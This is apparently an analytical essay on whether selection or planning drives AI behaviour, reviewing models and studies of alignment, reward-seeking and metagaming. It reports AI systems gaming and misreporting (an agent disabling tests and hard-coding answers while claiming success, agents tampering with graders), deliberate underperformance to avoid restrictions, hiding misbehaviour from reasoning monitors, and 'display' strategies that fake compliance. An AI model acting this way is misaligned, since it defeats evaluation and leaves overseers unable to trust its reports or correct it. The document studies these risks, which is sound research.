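Boudry observes that companies, regulators and consumers all push AI towards being obedient and helpful, "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". He sees this as a sign of how thoroughly people have domesticated AI. But the sycophantic GPT-4o update was also a proxy failure, in which optimising for a measure of helpfulness made the model less helpful.

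Both descriptions can be true, because domestication gives breeders more of the traits they select for, whether or not those traits are good for them. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar or cannabis for a stronger drug. They also point out that even if AI companies select for docility, the platforms that use their models may select for engagement or for getting past content filters.

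Boudry replies that such AI would still be domesticated. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and he attributes the harm to their pursuit of profit, not to blind evolution. This is a good answer to the claim that evolution would be to blame, but it doesn't make domestication reassuring. The tobacco comparison also fits the GPT-4o update imperfectly, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the model to flatter users. A closer parallel is what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to.

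In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that deception requires a deceiver that stands to gain from it. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know it is deceiving anything, but its genes spread if the markings work. Boudry says a deployed chatbot has no similar stake, because its spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. That is doubtful when companies train on ratings. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained gained nothing by lying about failed bookings, but training on its high ratings passed the habit on to its successors.

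Selecting AI systems that please people protects them from harms they dislike early enough to influence which systems are selected. For example, an AI system that openly defied its users would sell badly. The protection fails when people can't see the harm or have come to like it, as when some Claude users approved of conversations that had apparently misled them.

### A model in which helping people can pay

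Both sides of the domestication debate argue mostly by analogy. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) instead uses a mathematical model to study when selection would favour AI that helps people to its own disadvantage. The AIs in the model don't reason about human welfare or decide to cooperate.

The individuals are copies of AI models, each using the same fixed amount of computing power. Copies from the same model family or training recipe form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year.

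In each cycle, a copy earns resources such as revenue. A self-directed copy spends them all on making more copies. An aligned copy spends a fraction c of them, the cost of alignment, on providing a service to people. ("Aligned" here describes only what the copy does, unlike intent alignment.) Each lineage passes on a fixed aligned share, the proportion of its copies that help people.

In each cycle, a shock such as a fault in shared software hits every copy in the lineage with probability p. Copies then need someone to restore them. People restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target aligned copies. When s is 0.5 they choose at random, and when it is 1 they never make a mistake. The lineage may also be able to restore its own copies, and h is this ability as a fraction of what people can restore.

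Lo and Zhao's first result is that even when AI depends on people, selection favours helping them only if they direct some of the benefit back to the AI lineages that help. Suppose one lineage makes people richer, and they spend the money on computers that every lineage can use. Its rivals then gain just as much as it does, without giving up anything to help.

Restoration after a shock can do this. If people provide no other reward, and s is above 0.5, the aligned share that grows fastest in the long run is:

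aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

If the result is below zero, the share is zero, and if it is above one, the share is one.

The first term, p/c, is the hedge. Helping people insures a lineage against disasters, and this is worth more when disasters are frequent and helping requires little sacrifice. The second term, leakage, accounts for self-directed copies that people restore by mistake, which get this protection without helping people. The third term is substitution, because a lineage that can repair itself has less need of people.

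Leakage and substitution are both divided by 2s − 1, which is an aligned copy's chance of restoration minus a self-directed copy's. When that difference is small, helping people gives a copy little extra protection.

The hedge term is easiest to derive when targeting is perfect and the lineage can't restore itself. Only the aligned share of the lineage, f, returns after a shock. In a normal cycle, helping multiplies growth by 1 − cf. Growth compounds over cycles, so the best long-run share maximises the average logarithm, p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf). Setting the slope to zero gives f = p/c.

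### A worked example

Suppose a shock occurs in one cycle out of 50 on average (p = 0.02), and helping people uses 10% of a copy's resources (c = 0.1).

| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-restoration (h) | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 20% | 12.25% | 0% | 7.75% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 20% | 0% | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 20% | 12.25% | 12.25% | 0% |

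An example with one shock in 50 cycles shows why 20% does best in the first row. A lineage with no aligned copies grows fastest until the shock, which destroys it. A fully aligned lineage survives the shock intact but grows more slowly in the other 49 cycles. A lineage with 20% aligned copies loses most of its copies in the shock but still ends up about 13 times as large as the fully aligned one.

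The incentive to help people is fragile in this example. If the lineage can't restore itself, people's accuracy has to be above about 86% for selection to favour any aligned copies. Even if accuracy is perfect, the incentive disappears once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

Rewards in normal times have a much stronger effect. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours full alignment if the reward multiplied by 2s − 1 is at least as large as the cost, where s is accuracy. With a cost of 10% and an accuracy of 0.9, a reward worth 12.5% of a copy's normal earnings is enough. This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that steady human preferences can shape AI, provided people can tell which systems deserve the reward.

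### Why the incentive may not last

Selection among AI lineages can weaken the incentive to help people. Suppose a lineage can spend resources either on helping people or on its own repair systems. Once repair systems give more protection for the same resources, selection favours spending everything on repair, and the aligned share drops to zero. The incentive can also fade without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy's chance of rescue falls as the AI population grows. If the population can keep growing without human help, alignment eventually disappears.

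People may also become less selective about which AI systems they favour, because checking which ones help people takes effort, and those who don't check may benefit just as much from helpful AI. Lo and Zhao model careful and indiscriminate people as two inherited types. If both types share the benefits equally, the careful type always grows more slowly and eventually disappears.

Careful people who keep some of the benefit can survive, but only if there are enough of them to make AI helpful. In the worked example without self-restoration, careful people who never made a mistake would have to make up more than 71% of the population before selection favoured any aligned copies.

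Inheritance is a strange way to model how carefully people check AI. Societies often pay for checks that individuals would neglect, such as food inspection, and a government can start inspecting AI without waiting for careful parents to have more children than careless ones. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out such institutions. Their result is more plausible as a warning about what happens if everyone leaves the checking to someone else.

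### Enough alignment for people to survive

Selection might favour some alignment but too little for people to survive. In the model, aligned copies raise human population growth and self-directed copies lower it, and both effects increase as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If these effects grow without limit, and one self-directed copy does as much harm as one aligned copy does good, more than half of the copies must be aligned for people to survive. In the worked example, selection never favours aligning more than 20% of copies. For 20% to be enough, an aligned copy would have to do at least four times as much good as a self-directed one does harm.

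People are in danger of extinction when AI can outgrow them without their help. If AI depends entirely on people for repairs, a shrinking human population can repair less, so shocks reduce the number of AI copies and the pressure on people eases. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, AI that depends on people in this way can't drive them to extinction.

Between these cases, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when shocks occurred. In 52% of them, AI became aligned enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. In one pair of runs, people did well in the run with five early shocks and declined in the run with only one, because the five shocks slowed the growth of AI while people were still building up their capacity to restore it.

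### Penalties that reward pretending

People can also punish AI that doesn't serve them, for instance by refusing to deploy it. Lo and Zhao compare four inherited types of AI under such a policy. The self-directed type ignores people's wishes, and the compliant type serves people. The display type spends resources on looking compliant without helping, and the escape type spends resources on reproducing where people can't control it.

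In the example, compliance reduces a copy's growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%. People misjudge one in ten of the self-directed and compliant copies. The table shows each type's growth rate as a percentage of the rate a self-directed copy would have without any penalty.

| Growth lost as a penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.0% | 89.1% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
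| 30% | 73.0% | 87.3% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 19.0% | 81.9% | 85.0% | 80.0% |

Compliance is the best strategy only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, self-direction is best. Above it, display is best, because people sometimes punish compliant copies by mistake but never punish copies that spend resources on looking good.

Better evaluation would help more than harsher punishment here. If people misjudged only one copy in 20, compliance would beat display even under the maximum penalty. But if display took less effort than compliance, no penalty would make compliance win. Flattery suggests this can happen, since sounding helpful is often easier than being helpful.

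Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. They also cite the OpenAI evaluation that led to the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, where about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Those agents could plan, so their behaviour isn't evidence that selection alone would produce the same result.

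Successful penalties may not have a lasting effect either. Suppose people lift the restrictions and stop distinguishing between helpful and self-directed AI. If helping people means that fully aligned AI makes 5% fewer copies per cycle, and shocks are rare, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed copies falls to about 8% of its starting level over a human generation of 50 AI cycles.

### What the model leaves uncertain

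The predicted share depends on what counts as a generation, or cycle. Suppose shocks have a 2% chance of occurring each year, and helping people uses 10% of a cycle's resources. The hedge term is 20% if a cycle lasts a year, but only about 5% if it lasts three months. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their limit on the aligned share depends on this choice. Selection can also be very slow. In some of their simulations, it took a median of 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations, to come close to the predicted share.

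AI companies are unlikely to leave their models unchanged for that long. Engineers can redesign a model in a single cycle or copy a feature from a rival, and Boudry and Friederich argue that this mixing of lineages weakens natural selection. Lo and Zhao model the speed of deliberate redesign separately.

The hedge also requires copies in the same lineage to behave independently, so that some help people and others don't, but real copies of a model tend to behave alike. If all the copies in a lineage do the same thing in each cycle, Lo and Zhao find that selection favours either full alignment or none. In the worked example with perfect targeting, selection favours full alignment only if the lineage's ability to restore itself is below about 0.6% of people's. With an accuracy of 0.9, it favours self-direction even if the lineage can't restore itself at all.

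Companies also don't restore individual copies based on how each has behaved. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update, it replaced the whole version, and it brought GPT-4o back because paying customers wanted it. Selection between whole versions might favour helpfulness more strongly than it does in the model, or it might favour versions that users become attached to.

The definition of an aligned act is narrow because it requires the AI lineage to give something up. A chatbot that fixes a customer's software for a fee helps the customer and earns money for more copies, so selection can favour it without any hedge. But if the chatbot reinvests all the money, its work counts as self-directed in the model and is assumed to harm people. Human population growth, the model's measure of benefit and harm, is also a poor proxy for welfare, since birth rates in rich countries have fallen sharply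 as people have become healthier and wealthier.

Nobody has measured the main parameters. Lo and Zhao note that no recorded failures match their definition of a shock, so even p is highly uncertain. Without rewards or self-restoration, they tried 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of these combinations, and enough to meet the condition for human survival in 2.4%. Adding a reward worth 20% of a copy's earnings raised the second figure to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and aren't probabilities of what will happen.

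Targeting accuracy may be the easiest parameter to study, because researchers can compare what people reward with what serves them. Lo and Zhao assume that people do at least as well as chance, which is an accuracy of 0.5. But in the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied, people favoured potentially disempowering conversations. If people used such ratings to decide which systems to restore or reward, accuracy on this kind of harm would be below 0.5, and selection would favour no alignment at all.

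## How selection can produce systems that plan

Selection can produce systems that plan, so the two are not competing explanations of how people might lose control. Natural selection has no foresight, but it produced people, who can plan ahead. Planning takes time and energy, so an animal whose surroundings stay much the same can do well with fixed habits. A planner has the advantage when conditions change too fast for habits to adapt, because it can work out what to do instead of repeating what used to work.

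Selection can produce planners whose goals differ from what it favours. Human genes spread when people have children, yet many people use contraception because they want other things. Training could likewise produce an AI system that plans for something other than a high training score.

### How a policy that wants influence passes its tests

Part II of *What failure looks like* argues that machine learning could select for systems that plan. Christiano describes training as a search through a huge number of policies, or ways of choosing what to do, that refines those that score well. If progress continues, he expects the search to find policies that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve goals. Some of these policies may seek influence.

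Suppose one such policy has learned how training works. The engineers will alter or discard it if it scores badly and deploy it if it scores well, and deployment will give it chances to gain more influence. It therefore does the task as well as it can, and so does a policy whose only goal is the task. If both score equally well, the covariance between seeking influence and success is zero, and selection does not remove the trait. How common the trait becomes then depends on which kind of policy the search finds.

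Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. He worried because influence is useful for many different goals, while the goal the engineers intended is a narrow target. A system trying to raise a share price and one trying to prove theorems could both use money and computers.

His reason for reassurance was that training changes successful policies gradually. A system might learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too unsophisticated to score well by seeking influence, and later training would build on that start. But he added that the system may become that sophisticated before it fully grasps the intended goal. From then on, a little more influence-seeking would improve its score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal. Overall, he found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible,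 though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

Testing can make the problem worse. If a company deploys only models that behave well in a safety test, a model that seeks influence and recognises the test has good reason to behave well in it. The display type in Lo and Zhao's model also gains from looking compliant, but it follows a fixed strategy, while a planner can adapt its behaviour to each new test. Christiano concludes that people can suppress influence-seekers only while people understand something that the influence-seekers don't. Once AI systems outthink people, people will need AI to help with the testing, and training could make those systems seek influence too.

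Part II contains no data. In 2019, no AI system understood its own training well enough for anyone to check the argument.

### Habits that score well and systems that try to score well

A system could also want the score itself. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the term "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives centred on performing well in training and evaluations. A reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode (one attempt at a task). Other fitness-seekers might want training to reinforce each of their actions, or want to stay in use whatever their reward. Redwood Research considers such motives plausible because they are simple and fit everything that training rewards. Unlike Christiano's influence-seeker, a reward-seeker doesn't have to work out that doing well today would serve a distant ambition.

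Redwood Research contrasts fitness-seekers with schemers, whose copies all share a goal that requires control over the world's resources. A reward-seeker, which is one kind of fitness-seeker, cares only about its present task. It would report another copy's cheating if that raised its own reward, and developers could often easily give it what it wants. Developers are also more likely to notice it than a schemer, because it can't put off misbehaving until a better moment. A fitness-seeker that wants to stay deployed is the kind most like Christiano's influence-seeker, because it has a reason to hide anything that might alarm its developers.

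Many models have neither kind of motive and have only acquired habits that score well. For example, a model with a habit of adding error-handling code to every program would keep adding it after graders began to deduct marks for it, until training on the new scores gradually removed the habit. A model that was trying to score well would stop as soon as it learned of the change. Alexander Meinke, a scientist at Apollo Research, makes the same distinction between taking actions that lead to high reward and thinking about the grading process in order to optimise for it.

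Training on varied tasks may favour systems that try to achieve a goal over systems that act from habit. Suppose training consists of 100,000 attempts spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task. A system could practise a habit that helps with only one kind of task in just 100 attempts, but it could practise guessing what a grader wants in all 100,000. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, which offers simple models of how reward-seeking emerges, points out that the extra practice helps only if progress on one kind of task carries over to others. The commenter also thinks training might favour narrower motives because they make the best strategy for each task easier to find.

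We can't tell from the quality of a model's work which of these explanations is right. Redwood Research observes that current models often produce work that looks better than it is, as a fitness-seeker would. But it adds that a model may do poor work on hard-to-check tasks because training gave it no useful feedback on them, or because it isn't trying very hard.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

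A better test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) with OpenAI's o3, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. They used versions saved at different points in a training run that aimed only to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training.

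Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party preferred, so the models had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate. The researchers used training rather than a prompt to supply this information because models may treat such a prompt as a test. In one earlier trial, a model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that.

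Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished, leaders want honesty | Grader wants honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

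The late version did what the grader would reward in both cases. It broke the promise about as often before reading the documents as it did in the 87% condition, so the documents hadn't made it dishonest. It became honest when it learned that honesty would score well. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

They also tested preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's preference gained influence over o3 during training, whether it conflicted with the preferences of the company's leaders or users or with European law. This increase was clear in some sets of tasks and doubtful in others. The influence of the leaders, users and law relative to one another changed little.

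In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues used a model that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. Swapping the grader's preferred style with a rival's had an average effect of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. In a second pair of models, the effect rose from 2 points to 15.

This is close to the test for planning described earlier, because the documents gave the models information but no reward. The researchers gave the grader and the leaders equal space, so a general habit of going along with whatever it read would not have made o3 favour the grader.

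The trend calls for caution because it comes from one training run and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. But a model trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks. Also, a model needs very little planning to use the quotation marks a grader likes.

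There are signs of longer plans elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to gather information about hidden tests. Gathering information to score well later is a plan, even if the plan ends with the task. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent set-up.

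### Evidence from released models

OpenAI never released the version of o3 in the document experiment to customers. It compared that version with the released model in a March 2026 post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. "Metagaming" means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. For example, a model repairing a program might reason about which hidden tests someone will run on the program.

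During this part of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that o3 often recognised an alignment test and misbehaved anyway, contrary to the researchers' first guess that it was trying to identify tests so that it could behave well. It seemed to focus more on what would earn a reward. In the researchers' simplified environment, it also increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions.

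The training that followed, which included safety training, had mixed effects:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming in released o3 | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour in released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring low | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the first row meant that o3 had become honest or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In the second test, the model learned that a high score would block its own deployment. The released model sometimes underperformed on purpose, which OpenAI thinks was partly due to concern about deployment or restrictions on its abilities. Of these results, this underperformance is the closest to Christiano's influence-seeking, though it occurred in an artificial scenario and in about one attempt in nine.

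Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal conversations with its coding agent and 0.03% of ChatGPT turns. The two samples used different models, and the figures count only metagaming that the models wrote down.

Researchers can also look for unwritten reasoning in a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. They note that a detector found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading in those episodes. Claude Fable 5 represented tasks differently depending on how easy it would be to cheat on them. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which is good evidence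 that the representation was affecting what the model did.

According to a summary of the Fable system card by Digital Applied (2026), hidden awareness of grading appeared in about 24% of training episodes for coding tasks with a high risk of cheating, and 6% involved active exploitation. The rate was about 3% in real use. The awareness mostly affected how the model presented its work, not the code itself. For example, the model added caveats.

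The most recent results are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra more often mentions that it is being evaluated, and is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Apollo Research also tested Astra and, according to Transformer, a news site about AI, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Astra may well be better behaved than Sol, but a model that had only become better at recognising tests could produce the same figures, as Christiano warned.

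Some agents have also cooperated in pursuit of a score. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some agents in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach risked failing their own tasks to help others work on their automated scorer. This fits poorly with Redwood Research's expectation that reward-seekers will act selfishly.

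### Habit, imitation or pursuit

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2026), makes the best case for a more modest reading. It distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes", which stay the same whatever the model learns about its situation, from "flexible reward-pursuit", which adapts. Claude Fable 5 has verbal mannerisms that probably scored well with an automatic judge in training. If a user objects, the model can explain exactly why the mannerisms don't work on that user but then uses them again, whereas a model trying to please the user would stop.

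The essay also describes everyday programming with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that cheated so often in METR's tests. In its author's experience, Sol hardly ever cheats, and it gives good advice on software design even though there is no hidden answer to find. A model that always pursued reward would waste time looking for one. The essay accepts Højmark and colleagues' findings, but suggests that models pursue reward mainly when they recognise that a task looks like a graded episode.

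One of the researchers behind OpenAI's post on metagaming replied that models cheat fairly regularly in ordinary coding work too. Another commenter thought the deciding factor was how long a model runs without supervision. They sometimes write a few hundred test cases, tell an agent to continue until they all pass, and return hours later to a message reporting success, only to find that the agent has disabled 15 tests it considered impossible and hard-coded the expected answers to 10 others.

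Others suspect that models are imitating behavior described in text. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes experiments in which language models behaved badly because texts about misaligned AI described AI systems behaving that way. A comment on the blog version of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* suggests that training tasks resemble schoolwork, and so lead models to draw on text about students who try to work out what the examiner wants.

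Imitation could explain where o3 got the idea of a grader, but it can't by itself explain why the grader's influence grew during reinforcement learning, since the early and late versions had already learned from the same human texts. Selection may have strengthened an imitated role because the role scored well. Role-play can also involve planning. A model that plays an exam candidate by working out what the examiner will reward, and then doing it, is choosing its actions by their expected results.

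*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes two ways to find out what guides a model. Researchers can look inside it for the condition that triggers the behaviour, or they can make it believe that the condition has changed and see what it does. If the behaviour is a habit, it should continue even when the model learns that graders no longer reward it. If it is imitation, it should weaken when the grading system resembles nothing in human writing, or when developers remove stories about scheming AI from the training data. If the model is pursuing reward, it should work out an unfamiliar grading rule and look for another way to get reward when someone blocks the first. This research would be most useful on released models doing long tasks for customers, but there is little such evidence about them so far.

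### Systems sold as agents

Selection alone still explains a chatbot's verbal mannerisms well, along with the behavior of recommendation software that only predicts the next click. It may also explain much of the flattery in the experiments with user feedback. But it no longer fully explains models that learn from large numbers of checkable tasks. The late version of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, adjusted its honesty to what it believed about its grader.

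Companies are unlikely to reverse this, because much of what they sell is the ability to plan. In September 2026, OpenAI described "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and are meant to "handle everything". An agent that only repeated trained habits would be little help when a flight was cancelled or a supplier went bankrupt. Customers who give agents a target and leave them alone for hours also recreate the conditions in which models seem most inclined to pursue a score.

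But the evidence mostly concerns plans that end with the task. Apart from o3's deliberate underperformance, little of it suggests that models plan to gain lasting influence, and a reward-seeker has no obvious reason to. Reward-seeking behaviour alone may not show whether a model has such a plan, because Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both models that want approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other aim. These results therefore leave open the accounts by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues, in which no AI system plans the overall outcome.

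Redwood Research doubts that short-term motives will stay short-term. An agent given an unusually ambitious task might adopt a long-term goal and pass it to other agents through shared memory. This would need to happen only once if the goal led each agent that adopted it to spread it further. Selection would then favour that goal over others during deployment, and the agents could plan how to spread it.

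## What changes once systems plan

Two chatbots can be equally good at keeping people talking for different reasons. A selected chatbot repeats habits that kept users talking during training and A/B tests. A planning chatbot predicts how a user will respond to each possible reply and chooses the one that should keep them talking longest. On an ordinary day, their conversations might be nearly identical. But planning could make a system quicker to adapt, more inventive, more patient, better at working with other systems, and harder to correct.

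### Speed

A planner can respond to news before it affects the scores that drive selection. If a scandal made users suspicious of compliments, the planning chatbot could stop complimenting them at once, while the selected chatbot would continue until the company retrained it or a blunter version won an A/B test.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how quickly a population adapts when its environment changes permanently. It compares three processes. In Darwinian evolution, each lineage keeps its inherited behaviour, and the population changes only because better-adapted lineages outgrow the others. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn during their lives and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, the system also generates variants of its own behaviour in each generation, choosing how many to try, and keeps the one that an outside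 evaluator ranks best.

Individuals in the model choose between two actions, and chance determines which one succeeds in each generation. Those who chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds 60% of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members choose it. A lineage that always chose the likelier action would die out the first time that action failed.

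Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses per generation because its behaviour differs from this optimum. Let p be the probability that the first action succeeds, f the share of the lineage that chooses it, and m the number of offspring that each successful individual has. The lineage multiplies by mf when the first action succeeds and by m(1 − f) when the second does, so the average logarithm of its growth is ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f). Subtracting this from its value at the optimum, f = p, gives:

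growth regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is a KL divergence, the same measure of distance that engineers use as a penalty in chatbot training.

In Lo and Zhao's main example, the optimum moves from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one individual in 10,000 already has the new optimal behaviour. Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap in each generation. In a variant, it closes a random fraction, up to half.

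| Process | Generations needed to remove 99% of the regret |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, five variants per generation | 4.1 |

Lo and Zhao prove that the three processes keep this order in the long run if learning is fast enough. Learning must close more than 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap per generation, where Δ is the growth regret of the old behaviour in the new environment. Under Darwinian evolution, the unadapted lineage typically shrinks by this fraction each generation relative to the adapted one. The threshold is 7.8% in this example. If learning closed only 1% of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution would take 223 generations and lose to Darwinian evolution.

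In agent-directed evolution, the system has to try its variants and have an evaluator score them, so it is not yet planning in the sense used here. Lo and Zhao's model assumes that every variant moves towards the evaluator's target, which accounts for some of the speed. A planner that predicts well could be faster because it can reject bad options without trying them, but Lo and Zhao don't model this.

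### Reaching the wrong target sooner

Lo and Zhao also consider an inaccurate evaluator. Suppose the true optimum is 0.7, but the evaluator gives higher scores to variants closer to 0.9, and both search and learning follow those scores. The system ends up at 0.9, where its growth regret is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.154 per generation. Since e^(−0.154) is about 0.86, the system's growth factor is roughly 14% lower in each generation than it could be, as long as the evaluator stays inaccurate.

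The table follows a system that starts at 0.5 and moves about a third of the remaining distance to 0.9 each generation. This is the typical pace in Lo and Zhao's example with one variant. The evaluator treats 0.9 as the optimum when estimating lost growth.

| Generation | Behaviour | Lost growth according to the evaluator | Growth really lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 31% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 9% | 0.1% |
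| 5 | 0.85 | 1% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.89 | Under 0.1% | 13% |

The system improves at first, because moving towards 0.9 also takes it towards 0.7. It then overshoots, and by the tenth generation it does worse than at the start, even though its scores from the evaluator have improved throughout. More search only makes this happen sooner. With a very large number of variants, the system would close 55% of the gap per generation and be losing 13% of its growth after about five generations.

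Selection on real outcomes can correct the error if some lineage still behaves correctly. Suppose one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that stays at 0.7. Once the other lineage has settled at 0.9, the ratio of the right lineage to the wrong one typically grows by 17% per generation, so the right lineage reaches half the population in about 60 generations. If the evaluator's target were 0.75, the loss would be only 0.6% per generation, but the correction would take about 1,440 generations.

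Customers might correct a chatbot company by leaving for a rival that gives better advice. But this works only if they can tell the advice is better and if some rival doesn't use the same faulty measure.

Lo and Zhao cite a real case of a faulty measure from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and keep the changes that score well. One test checked whether agents claimed to have used tools when they hadn't. An agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test relied on, without fixing the problem.

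### Strategies nobody has tried

In Lo and Zhao's Darwinian model, which leaves out mutation, a population never acquires the new optimal behaviour if nobody has it at the start. Real training produces new behaviour by chance, but it can reward a reply only after that reply has occurred. For example, a chatbot shaped by selection might end its messages with a teasing question because many earlier messages that ended that way kept users talking.

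The planning chatbot can go further. Suppose a user mentions a custody hearing in three weeks. The chatbot might offer to keep all the user's records and rehearse their testimony every evening, because it predicts the user would then find it hard to leave. It could do this even if no chatbot had done so before.

People would therefore get less warning. A selected habit has to occur many times before it becomes common, so a company that reads its logs can find early examples, whereas a new plan may have none. But a new plan is untested, and a planner that understands people poorly will often misjudge whether it will work. The user might find the offer intrusive and stop using the chatbot.

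### Losses now for gains later

The planning chatbot could tell a tired user to go to bed because it predicts that the user will then trust it more and keep coming back for years. The selected chatbot would be unlikely to learn to do this if the company scored each conversation by its length. Someone who read only that conversation might conclude that the planning chatbot was the one acting in the user's interest.

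But giving something up now for a later gain doesn't prove that a system plans. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated software that recommends political content and trained it by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from one of Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The software consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, so that later recommendations matching their new views succeeded more often. Q-learning needs a lot of experience to discover this strategy, whereas a planner that understood polarisation could use it on its first user.

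Engineers can't easily prevent this by hiding users' opinions from the software, because the software never receives those opinions directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends appear in the photos. Their records are identical, and the software can still influence what each comes to believe.

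Companies increasingly train recommendation software for long-term engagement, which narrows the difference between the two chatbots. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that the usual measures would count software as successful even if it completely overwrote a user's preferences, as long as the user stayed engaged. It proposes comparing people's preferences with how they would have developed without the software. This could help against both selection and planning, but it requires estimating what the user would otherwise have preferred.

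### Coordination between systems

Selection can give chatbots from rival companies the same habits, because the same things please their users. It is much less likely to produce an arrangement that benefits a chatbot only if another chatbot does its part. Suppose two chatbots would both gain if each recommended the other to the same user. If each happens to do this in one conversation in 1,000, independently of the other, only one user in a million receives both recommendations, so training would have almost nothing to reward. Two planning chatbots that could communicate might agree to do it.

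*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a fictional example on a much larger scale. Three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories, and one is expanding faster than the others. They agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid conflict, and each fortifies its own sector in case of a later war. Selection might favour organisations that avoid destructive wars, but it would need many such contests, and there is only one Earth to divide.

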